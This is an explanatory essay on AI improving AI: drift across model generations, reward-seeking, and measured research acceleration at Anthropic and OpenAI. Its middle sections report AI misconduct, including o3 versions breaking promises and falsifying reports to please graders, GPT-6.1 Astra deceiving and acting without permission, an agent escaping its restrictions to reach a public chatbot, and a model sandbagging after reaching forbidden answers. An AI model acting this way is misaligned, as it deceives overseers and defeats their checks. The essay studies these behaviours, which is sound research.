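Tests can't fully verify ordinary software, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, or fail in a situation that no test covers. Repeatedly training a model on programs that pass moves it towards whatever the tests reward. Training on more programs won't fix this bias, because it is the same for every program. Better tests will, and AI can help write them, although a model may overlook the same cases in its tests as in its programs.

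The critique is strongest for work that only a judge's opinion can assess, such as essays, advice or the choice of a research project. If the judge is a copy of the model that produced the work, its decisions add little new information. A stronger judge can improve the model up to the judge's own level, but further training may then teach the model the judge's mistakes. Human ratings have the same limit, especially on questions the model already answers better than the raters would. Even when the judge rightly accepts an answer, training on it may give the successor other traits that the judge missed.

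Experiments fall in between. The result of a training run comes from outside the model's beliefs, but the same noise and shared biases that affect tests of single changes can distort it.

Agents doing AI research can write faster chip programs and learn almost indefinitely from how long the programs take to run. They can also test new training methods by how well the resulting model predicts human text it has not seen. Choosing which projects will matter in a year has no comparable test, because the answer comes late and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have turned out. Training on model-generated data is therefore much more likely to sustain the feedback loop in narrow, checkable skills than in research judgement. Research judgement can improve through such training only as fast as developers find better evidence about which judgements were right.

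## Drift in goals and standards across model generations

Training can change a model's tendencies as well as its skills. If each model helps to train, test or grade its successor, a small change in those tendencies can pass from one generation to the next and grow. How much it grows depends on whether the changes in each generation go in the same direction and how strongly developers correct them.

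### How drift adds up

Suppose researchers could measure how far a model's behaviour deviates from what they intended. Each successor inherits its predecessor's deviation and adds a new change. If the changes are random, with a typical size of 1, they partly cancel out, and the typical deviation after n generations is √n. If every change has size 1 and goes in the same direction, the deviation after n generations is n.

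Now suppose that developers also correct a fifth of the existing deviation in each cycle:

new deviation = 0.8 × old deviation + 1

Once the deviation reaches 5, the correction removes 1 and the bias adds 1, so the deviation stays there. In general, with a bias of b, the deviation settles at b/c, where c is the fraction of the deviation that developers correct in each generation.

| Generations | Random changes | Constant bias | Constant bias, a fifth corrected each time |
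|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 5.0 |

Even a weak correction therefore stops a steady bias from growing forever, but only if it acts on all of the bias. If tests detect only nine-tenths of the bias, the detected part settles at 4.5, while the undetected part grows by 0.1 a generation and exceeds it after 45 generations.

Drift can also compound. A grader that is too generous might train a successor that is even more generous. If this adds 10% of the existing deviation in each generation, the deviation settles at 10 instead of 5. If it adds 30%, this is more than the correction removes, and the deviation eventually grows by about 10% a generation without limit.

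Something similar happens within a single training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a "reward model" that predicts human ratings scores a language model's answers. The experimenters edited the reward model to give higher scores to two kinds of formatting, then trained the language model for 400 steps with a penalty that pulled it back towards its earlier behaviour. The formatting at first became more common at the same rate regardless of the penalty's strength, then levelled off. Quadrupling the penalty lowered the plateau by about half, whereas simple theory predicts three-quarters. The training process itself may have added some resistance to change.

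### When a measure parts from its aim

Some drift comes from the proxy that developers use, which is a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

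A proxy often works well at first and fails later. Suppose a grader gives a research report 1 point for each unit of correctness and half a point for each unit of polish. Early on, a day of training can add one unit of either, so training for correctness raises the score faster. Once the easy mistakes are fixed, a day might add only 0.4 units of correctness but still one unit of polish. Training then favors polish, and the score keeps rising, though more slowly, while the research stops getting better. The reports get worse if polish also makes them longer and harder to check.

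A developer can fix this by changing the measure. If the measure stays the same, the model moves towards a fixed wrong target, as it does with a biased verifier. But when models grade the work, the standard can change too.

This drift could start with models that prefer their own output to better human work, as Epoch AI found in its November tests of six models. Epoch's researchers test models on tasks from their regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and say they apply the same standards that they expect of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models met those standards (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

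Suppose a person's research plan deserves 8 out of 10 and a model's plan deserves 7, but the model adds 2 points to anything that resembles its own work. It will score its own plan 9 and choose it over the better one. If a developer trains a successor on such choices, the successor will write more plans like the model's, and it may also learn to prefer them more strongly. Epoch's tests can't show whether the preference grows, because they compare models with people, not with the models' successors.

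### Traits that spread without a reward

Drift can also occur in a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many situations, including ones in which nobody is grading it. Some of these traits spread although no grader rewards them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. In its simplest form,

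change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

Covariance measures how much two things vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers are correct 60% of the time while plain ones are correct 50% of the time. Training reinforces correct answers, whether or not they flatter. The covariance between flattery and correctness is 0.025, and the average success rate is 0.55. Dividing the first by the second shows that the share of flattering answers rises by about 4.5 percentage points in one round. If the success rates stay the same for ten rounds, about 86% of answers will be flattering.

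The result depends heavily on how many of the model's answers are flattering at the start. If only 1% had been, about 6% would be flattering after ten rounds. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a related effect as "rich-get-richer dynamics". If each generation of models learns from its predecessor's outputs, a trait that one generation picks up by accident can start out more common in the next.

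Researchers in this area worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not its developers would approve. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes this trait more likely.

In a simple example, training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that worked in it. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. If all 20 rounds use that kind of task, both strategies double 20 times and the trick keeps its lead. If every round uses a different kind of task, each with its own trick of the same starting weight, then each trick doubles only once, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times and ends up with about 500 times the weight of any one trick.

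In the post's model, if training tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can outcompete other strategies no matter how rare it is at the start. If real training behaves like the model, varied tasks favour any strategy that works on many of them. Developers want varied training because it makes models more broadly capable, but it could also make them more reward-seeking.

### Models that learn to please their grader

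Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, looked for this trait in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from different stages of one long reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

A model that follows its grader is hard to tell apart from one that follows its developer, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred, say, single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style it associated with the grader, the model was seeking reward. To check the method, they first tried it on models deliberately trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and in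 most tests it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please.

Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

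They then repeated the experiment with a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
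| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it trained on any of the documents. Its honesty in the other case depended largely on what it had learned about the grader, so a safety test that it recognised as checking honesty would have made it look far more trustworthy than it was. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

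This makes reward-seeking harder to correct than a bad habit that graders can see. If the model correctly predicts what the grader wants, it scores as well as an honest model, and training has nothing to penalise. In the drift calculation, the fraction c that developers correct could be close to zero. But the four versions came from a single run without safety training. The experiment shows that the trait can grow during training, but not how much of it a finished model passes on.

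Researchers also disagree about how far such a trait spreads beyond the tasks that produced it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give immoral advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst-designed training tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to grading or hacking. When Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did some of the harmful things it otherwise refused.

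If reward-seeking occurs mostly in graded tasks, ordinary users may rarely notice it. It is a bigger problem in AI research, because an agent that runs experiments usually has a score to raise.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also inherit a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picked up the obsession and named cats as its favourite animal, which a filter for mentions of cats could not have prevented because the training data contained none.

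Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trait transferred most strongly when the added set was intermediate in size, and did not transfer at all when they trained every weight in the model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. After training with a prompt that mentioned ChatGPT, one student model named wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that mentioned Qwen.

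This suggests that such hidden signals are probably not a major source of drift in frontier models whose developers train all the weights. The question isn't settled, however, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Traits that are visible in the data are a more likely source of drift. If a model writes overconfident summaries of its experiments and its successor trains on them, the successor has thousands of examples of overconfidence to imitate.

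### What happens over repeated cycles

Two experiments followed a model through many rounds of improving its own work. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual accuracy, with up to 20 cycles of improvement on each. They measured drift with an index that combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of the outputs, and treated 0.44 as the danger level.

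Drift rose in the first few cycles and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35, depending on the kind of task. Programming scores improved by 18% and mathematics scores by 17%, with no violations of the rules the researchers had set. Truthfulness improved by only 4%, with slightly more drift and 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. As with other kinds of self-improvement, the results were best where answers are easy to check.

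These averages are low partly because the researchers stopped work on a task if its drift passed the danger level. Even so, drift was still trending upwards on 68 of the tasks. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the process settled: 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another.

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. With the model's randomness turned off, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. With the usual randomness, the edits shrank by about 60% a round towards a floor of 0.7%. Gemini, a different model, judged ten of the abstracts from the runs without randomness and chose the final version every time.

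The abstracts settled into GPT-5.5's idea of a good abstract because the same model, with the same preferences, revised them in every round. A successor with slightly different preferences would settle on a different version, and over a long line of successors the abstracts could change a lot, even if each model stopped editing after three rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drift between generations. A direct test would be to train a series of models, each graded only by the one before, and compare the last with the first using tests that none of them had written.

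### Whether drift slows the loop

Drift slows progress when developers stop to correct it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, carried on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

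According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful in a long research project, so correcting the drift could also have made the model somewhat worse at research.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out, a fairly short delay. If a generation normally takes six months and each one needed five extra weeks of correction, progress would be about 16% slower. A single delay matters much less. Shelving a release also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model in its own research.

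Mint reports that in a separate incident on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company ended the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. This pause slows the loop of AI improving AI, as does Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run, partly to improve alignment.

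But drift need not slow AI progress if it leaves research ability intact. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the new model "pretty misaligned". He credits it with solving extremely hard problems, but says it often goes beyond what users asked for and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If this one commentator is right, OpenAI gained a more capable research assistant but kept a problem that had contributed to the previous one's failure.

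Whether reward-seeking harms research depends on the grader. If the test is sound, an agent that wants a high score for making a program faster has to make it faster. If the agent can raise its score by misleading the grader, some of the improvements that its developers accept will be worthless. Suppose the loop gain would be 1.2 if every accepted gain were real, but a fifth of them are false. The loop gain then falls to 0.96, below the level of 1 needed for the acceleration to sustain itself.

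Some models already cheat on tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Developers can catch much of this cheating by repeating important results with different tests, though this takes computing power and time.

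Acceleration could also make drift worse by leaving less time to correct it. Suppose a safety team can correct a fifth of the deviation in a six-month generation. If generations shrink to one month and the team works no faster, it corrects only about 3.6% in each. If bias adds one unit of deviation per generation, the total then settles at about 27 units instead of 5. AI systems could speed up the safety work too, but they might share the faults they were looking for.

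Reward-seeking models may at least be easier to manage than models with long-term plans of their own. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that copies of such a model generally don't share a goal, since each cares only about the reward for its current actions. It also points out that modest payments would satisfy many of them. Redwood Research still expects vastly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

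OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests revealed the model's deception. A model that deceived people only when it expected not to be checked would have done better on those tests, so the company would have had less reason to delay it.

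## What measurements at AI companies show

Mistakes, noise and drift all lower the loop gain, but we can't work out from theory by how much. AI companies can measure this more easily because they can see how fast their models improve and how much of the work AI does. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this, and Anthropic also let outside researchers examine its internal data.

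### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The outside researchers, from METR, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this judgement on several kinds of evidence and would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

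The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of 1.7, made without the newest models, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. A single jump might come from a discovery that works only once, whereas a steeper trend is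 more likely to continue. The three unreleased models favour the steeper trend, but they are a small sample.

METR's rough guess is that 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. It thinks other causes probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR had records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff, who said that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few important contributions by itself. METR saw signs that this would soon change.

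Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

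Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

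Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models and free use of them. But METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

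METR also listed reasons why the true acceleration might be smaller. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic's models may have improved less at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025, the period METR used for comparison, may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 30% higher, the 1.9-fold acceleration shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or chips would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that bottlenecks will soon end the acceleration. But METR has little confidence in its finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

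### Computing power and new training methods as rival explanations

Besides help from AI, the most obvious explanation for a jump in capability is more computing power. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump seen with Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked information suggested that this model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, its training may have used more computation than the earlier trend predicted, and progress could slow again once computation returned to that trend. The article also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to Epoch AI's, which would inflate the scores it reports.

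METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training computation, was confident that faster growth in that computation did not cause the acceleration. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. But companies also need chips for experiments and for running agents, and the money for those chips has been growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

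Suppose a company doubles the number of agents working on its research because its customers pay it twice as much. It would be fair to credit AI with any resulting acceleration in progress, but the acceleration would stop if revenue stopped growing, so it would not be self-sustaining. METR's 80% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the speed-up would remain with a fixed stock of chips.

A change in training methods can also cause a temporary acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, so Epoch AI could not separate the causes.

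Progress accelerated on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such tasks. If that is right, a new training method can make progress look faster on the tasks developers train for while other abilities improve at the old rate. The same could be true of Anthropic's acceleration, which METR measured only on well-specified tasks.

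### How much faster researchers work

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what eight times as much code implies about research. He assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before. All the economic models he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

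An example shows why the assumption about quality matters. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on other work, and the other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the new code takes three times as many lines to do the same job, the real amount of code grows only about 2.7-fold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

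Some of Anthropic's other results measure skill more directly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also tests each new model on making some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. Anthropic's frontier models don't necessarily train any faster, since production code may have much less room for improvement. Nobody has audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

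Staff surveys give the highest estimates. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual workers do. In an earlier survey about Mythos Preview, respondents estimated a fourfold gain, but METR (2026) notes that only four of 18 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on its scaffold.

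| What the estimate covers | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Researcher output implied by that code, according to Kwa | More than 2 times |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff in October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Speed of progress on Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times |

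These figures can all be roughly right, because people's work only partly determines how fast models improve. Cotra works backwards in three steps from the doubled rate to the increase in labour it would require.

The first step accounts for training computation, which also makes models more capable. If better algorithms used to provide half of all progress and computation still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

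The second step accounts for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which is a factor of four to nine.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher rate, each discovery takes more work, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten. This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

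Cotra says that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. But the match only weakly supports either number, because the polls were informal and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour accounted for two-thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, the second step would give a factor of about three to five.

Cotra's last step also implies that AI has to contribute more and more to keep the rate of progress at twice its old level, because ideas keep getting harder to find. A flat rate would therefore be compatible with rapidly increasing help from AI.

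### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measured how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these estimates, which group tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks that involved launching one, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one made no difference to the others, an agent would complete all three unaided only about 7% of the time. People would often have to step in, as Amdahl's law would lead us to expect.

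These estimates concern actual work, so they are more informative about research than most benchmarks. However, the mix of tasks may change over time. As researchers come to trust an agent more, they may give it harder tasks, which would hide some of its improvement. They may also learn which tasks it does well and give it more of those, which would exaggerate the improvement.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Taken literally, the second answer means that six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two companies use different models and asked different questions. People may also find it easier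 to imagine losing a tool for three months than losing colleagues.

Researchers are using far more computation to run agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, more than double the threshold a month earlier. Some of the agents' contribution may therefore come from running them more, rather than from better models.

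### Time horizons and Naam's objection

METR's time horizons let us compare models across companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR normally treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length, even if few people tried it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in those times and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times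 could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would barely affect the doubling time because it changes every horizon by the same proportion.

One possible bias could also affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who work faster, those tasks would seem shorter than they should compared with the easier ones. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

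The models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the argument that a feedback loop works best where a verifier can check the answer. They also matter for AI research, which requires deciding what to test and which results to believe.

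In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about both AI's present abilities and their future growth. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon on real research is only about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the longest METR has reported. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them, while real work is messier.

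Time horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can do real research unaided. The comparison between METR's results and OpenAI's is not exact, though, because METR reports on the best public model from any company and OpenAI reports on its own agents.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to assess. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's table shows that agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At a success rate below 80%, task length therefore more than doubled in seven months. So growth may have been slow for work that nobody checks but fast for work where people can discard the failures.

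Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so his argument can't show that METR was wrong about a doubling there. The two findings are compatible, because agents that fail at half their tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on the other half.

### What a doubled rate implies about the loop gain

Anthropic has set its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, but found it plausible that the company's July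 models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires a loop gain above 1, and neither of these is that threshold. Below it, feedback multiplies the rate of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − gain), so a steady loop gain of 0.5 would also double the rate. Progress would then stay twice as fast as without feedback and not accelerate further unless something else changed.

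The same formula turns any measured speed-up into a loop gain. If progress is k times as fast as during an earlier period, and the feedback has had time to build up,

gain now = 1 − (1 − gain then) ÷ k

The result depends on how much AI was already helping in the earlier period:

| Measured speed-up | Gain now if there was no feedback before | Gain now if it was 0.2 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 | 0.38 |
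| 1.9 times | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 0.73 |

If part of the acceleration had another cause, the gain is lower. Suppose outside causes would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.2 and AI's help raised it from 1.2 to 2. The loop gain is then 0.4. These values are roughly similar to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from staff productivity, but they all assume that the rate has settled.

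If the feedback is still building up, the loop gain may already be above 1. Imagine that AI starts to contribute to research today, that each trip round the loop takes the same time, and that people and chips keep supplying one unit of progress per cycle. The rate of progress in each cycle is then 1 plus the loop gain times the rate in the previous cycle:

| Cycles since feedback began | Loop gain of 0.5 | Loop gain of 1 | Loop gain of 1.2 |
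|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

A company that measures a doubled rate could be near the end of the first column of rates or near the start of either of the other two. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes at least one rate from each column.

Further measurements of the rate would help show whether the loop is above the threshold. Each increase in the rate is half as large as the last if the gain is 0.5, and 20% larger than the last if the gain is 1.2. But the gain may rise as AI takes over more of the research. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the rate would climb from two to five times its original level, and for a while this would look just like a loop above the threshold. A faster inflow of money and chips could look the same.

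The clearest test would hold outside inputs constant. A company could give one research group a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, including the chips that run its agents, and have it use each model it builds to develop the next. If the group started at a rate of 2, a loop gain of 0.5 would reduce the rate to 1 after one cycle and 0.5 after two, while a loop gain of 1.2 would raise it to 2.4 and then 2.9. Frontier companies are unlikely to restrict much of their research in this way, and a small group might still get outside input through ideas developed elsewhere in the company.

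A cheaper test would give similar teams the same number of chips but either a new model or an older one, and compare how much each team improves an AI system in a few weeks. The company would also need to record how much research each improvement takes. Suppose the new model raises a team's research output by 20%. If the next improvement of the same size needs 30% more research than the last, it will take about 8% longer to make, and the loop gain is below 1. If it needs only 10% more research, it will take about 8% less time, and the loop gain is above 1.

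## How takeoff speed changes the analysis of risk

AI research may one day run ten times as fast as it does now, but elections, court cases and vaccine factories probably won't. The table shows how this mismatch affects three planning figures. "Ordinary progress" means progress at the pace of research before AI sped it up.

| | Usual pace | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a danger that is two years of ordinary progress away | 24 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
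| Ordinary progress during a six-month accident investigation | 6 months | 24 months | 60 months |
| Ordinary progress between a leader and a rival three months behind | 3 months | 12 months | 30 months |

### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between the first clear sign of a danger and the danger itself. It shrinks in proportion to the speed-up in AI progress, though the pace would probably rise over some months rather than jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that the pace could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay near past estimates and no other bottleneck appears. If the pace grew exponentially over that period, two years of progress at the original pace would take 11 months, and the next two years' worth would take just over four months. Most of the warning time would come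 at the start, when the acceleration is hardest to distinguish from a year of unusually fast ordinary progress.

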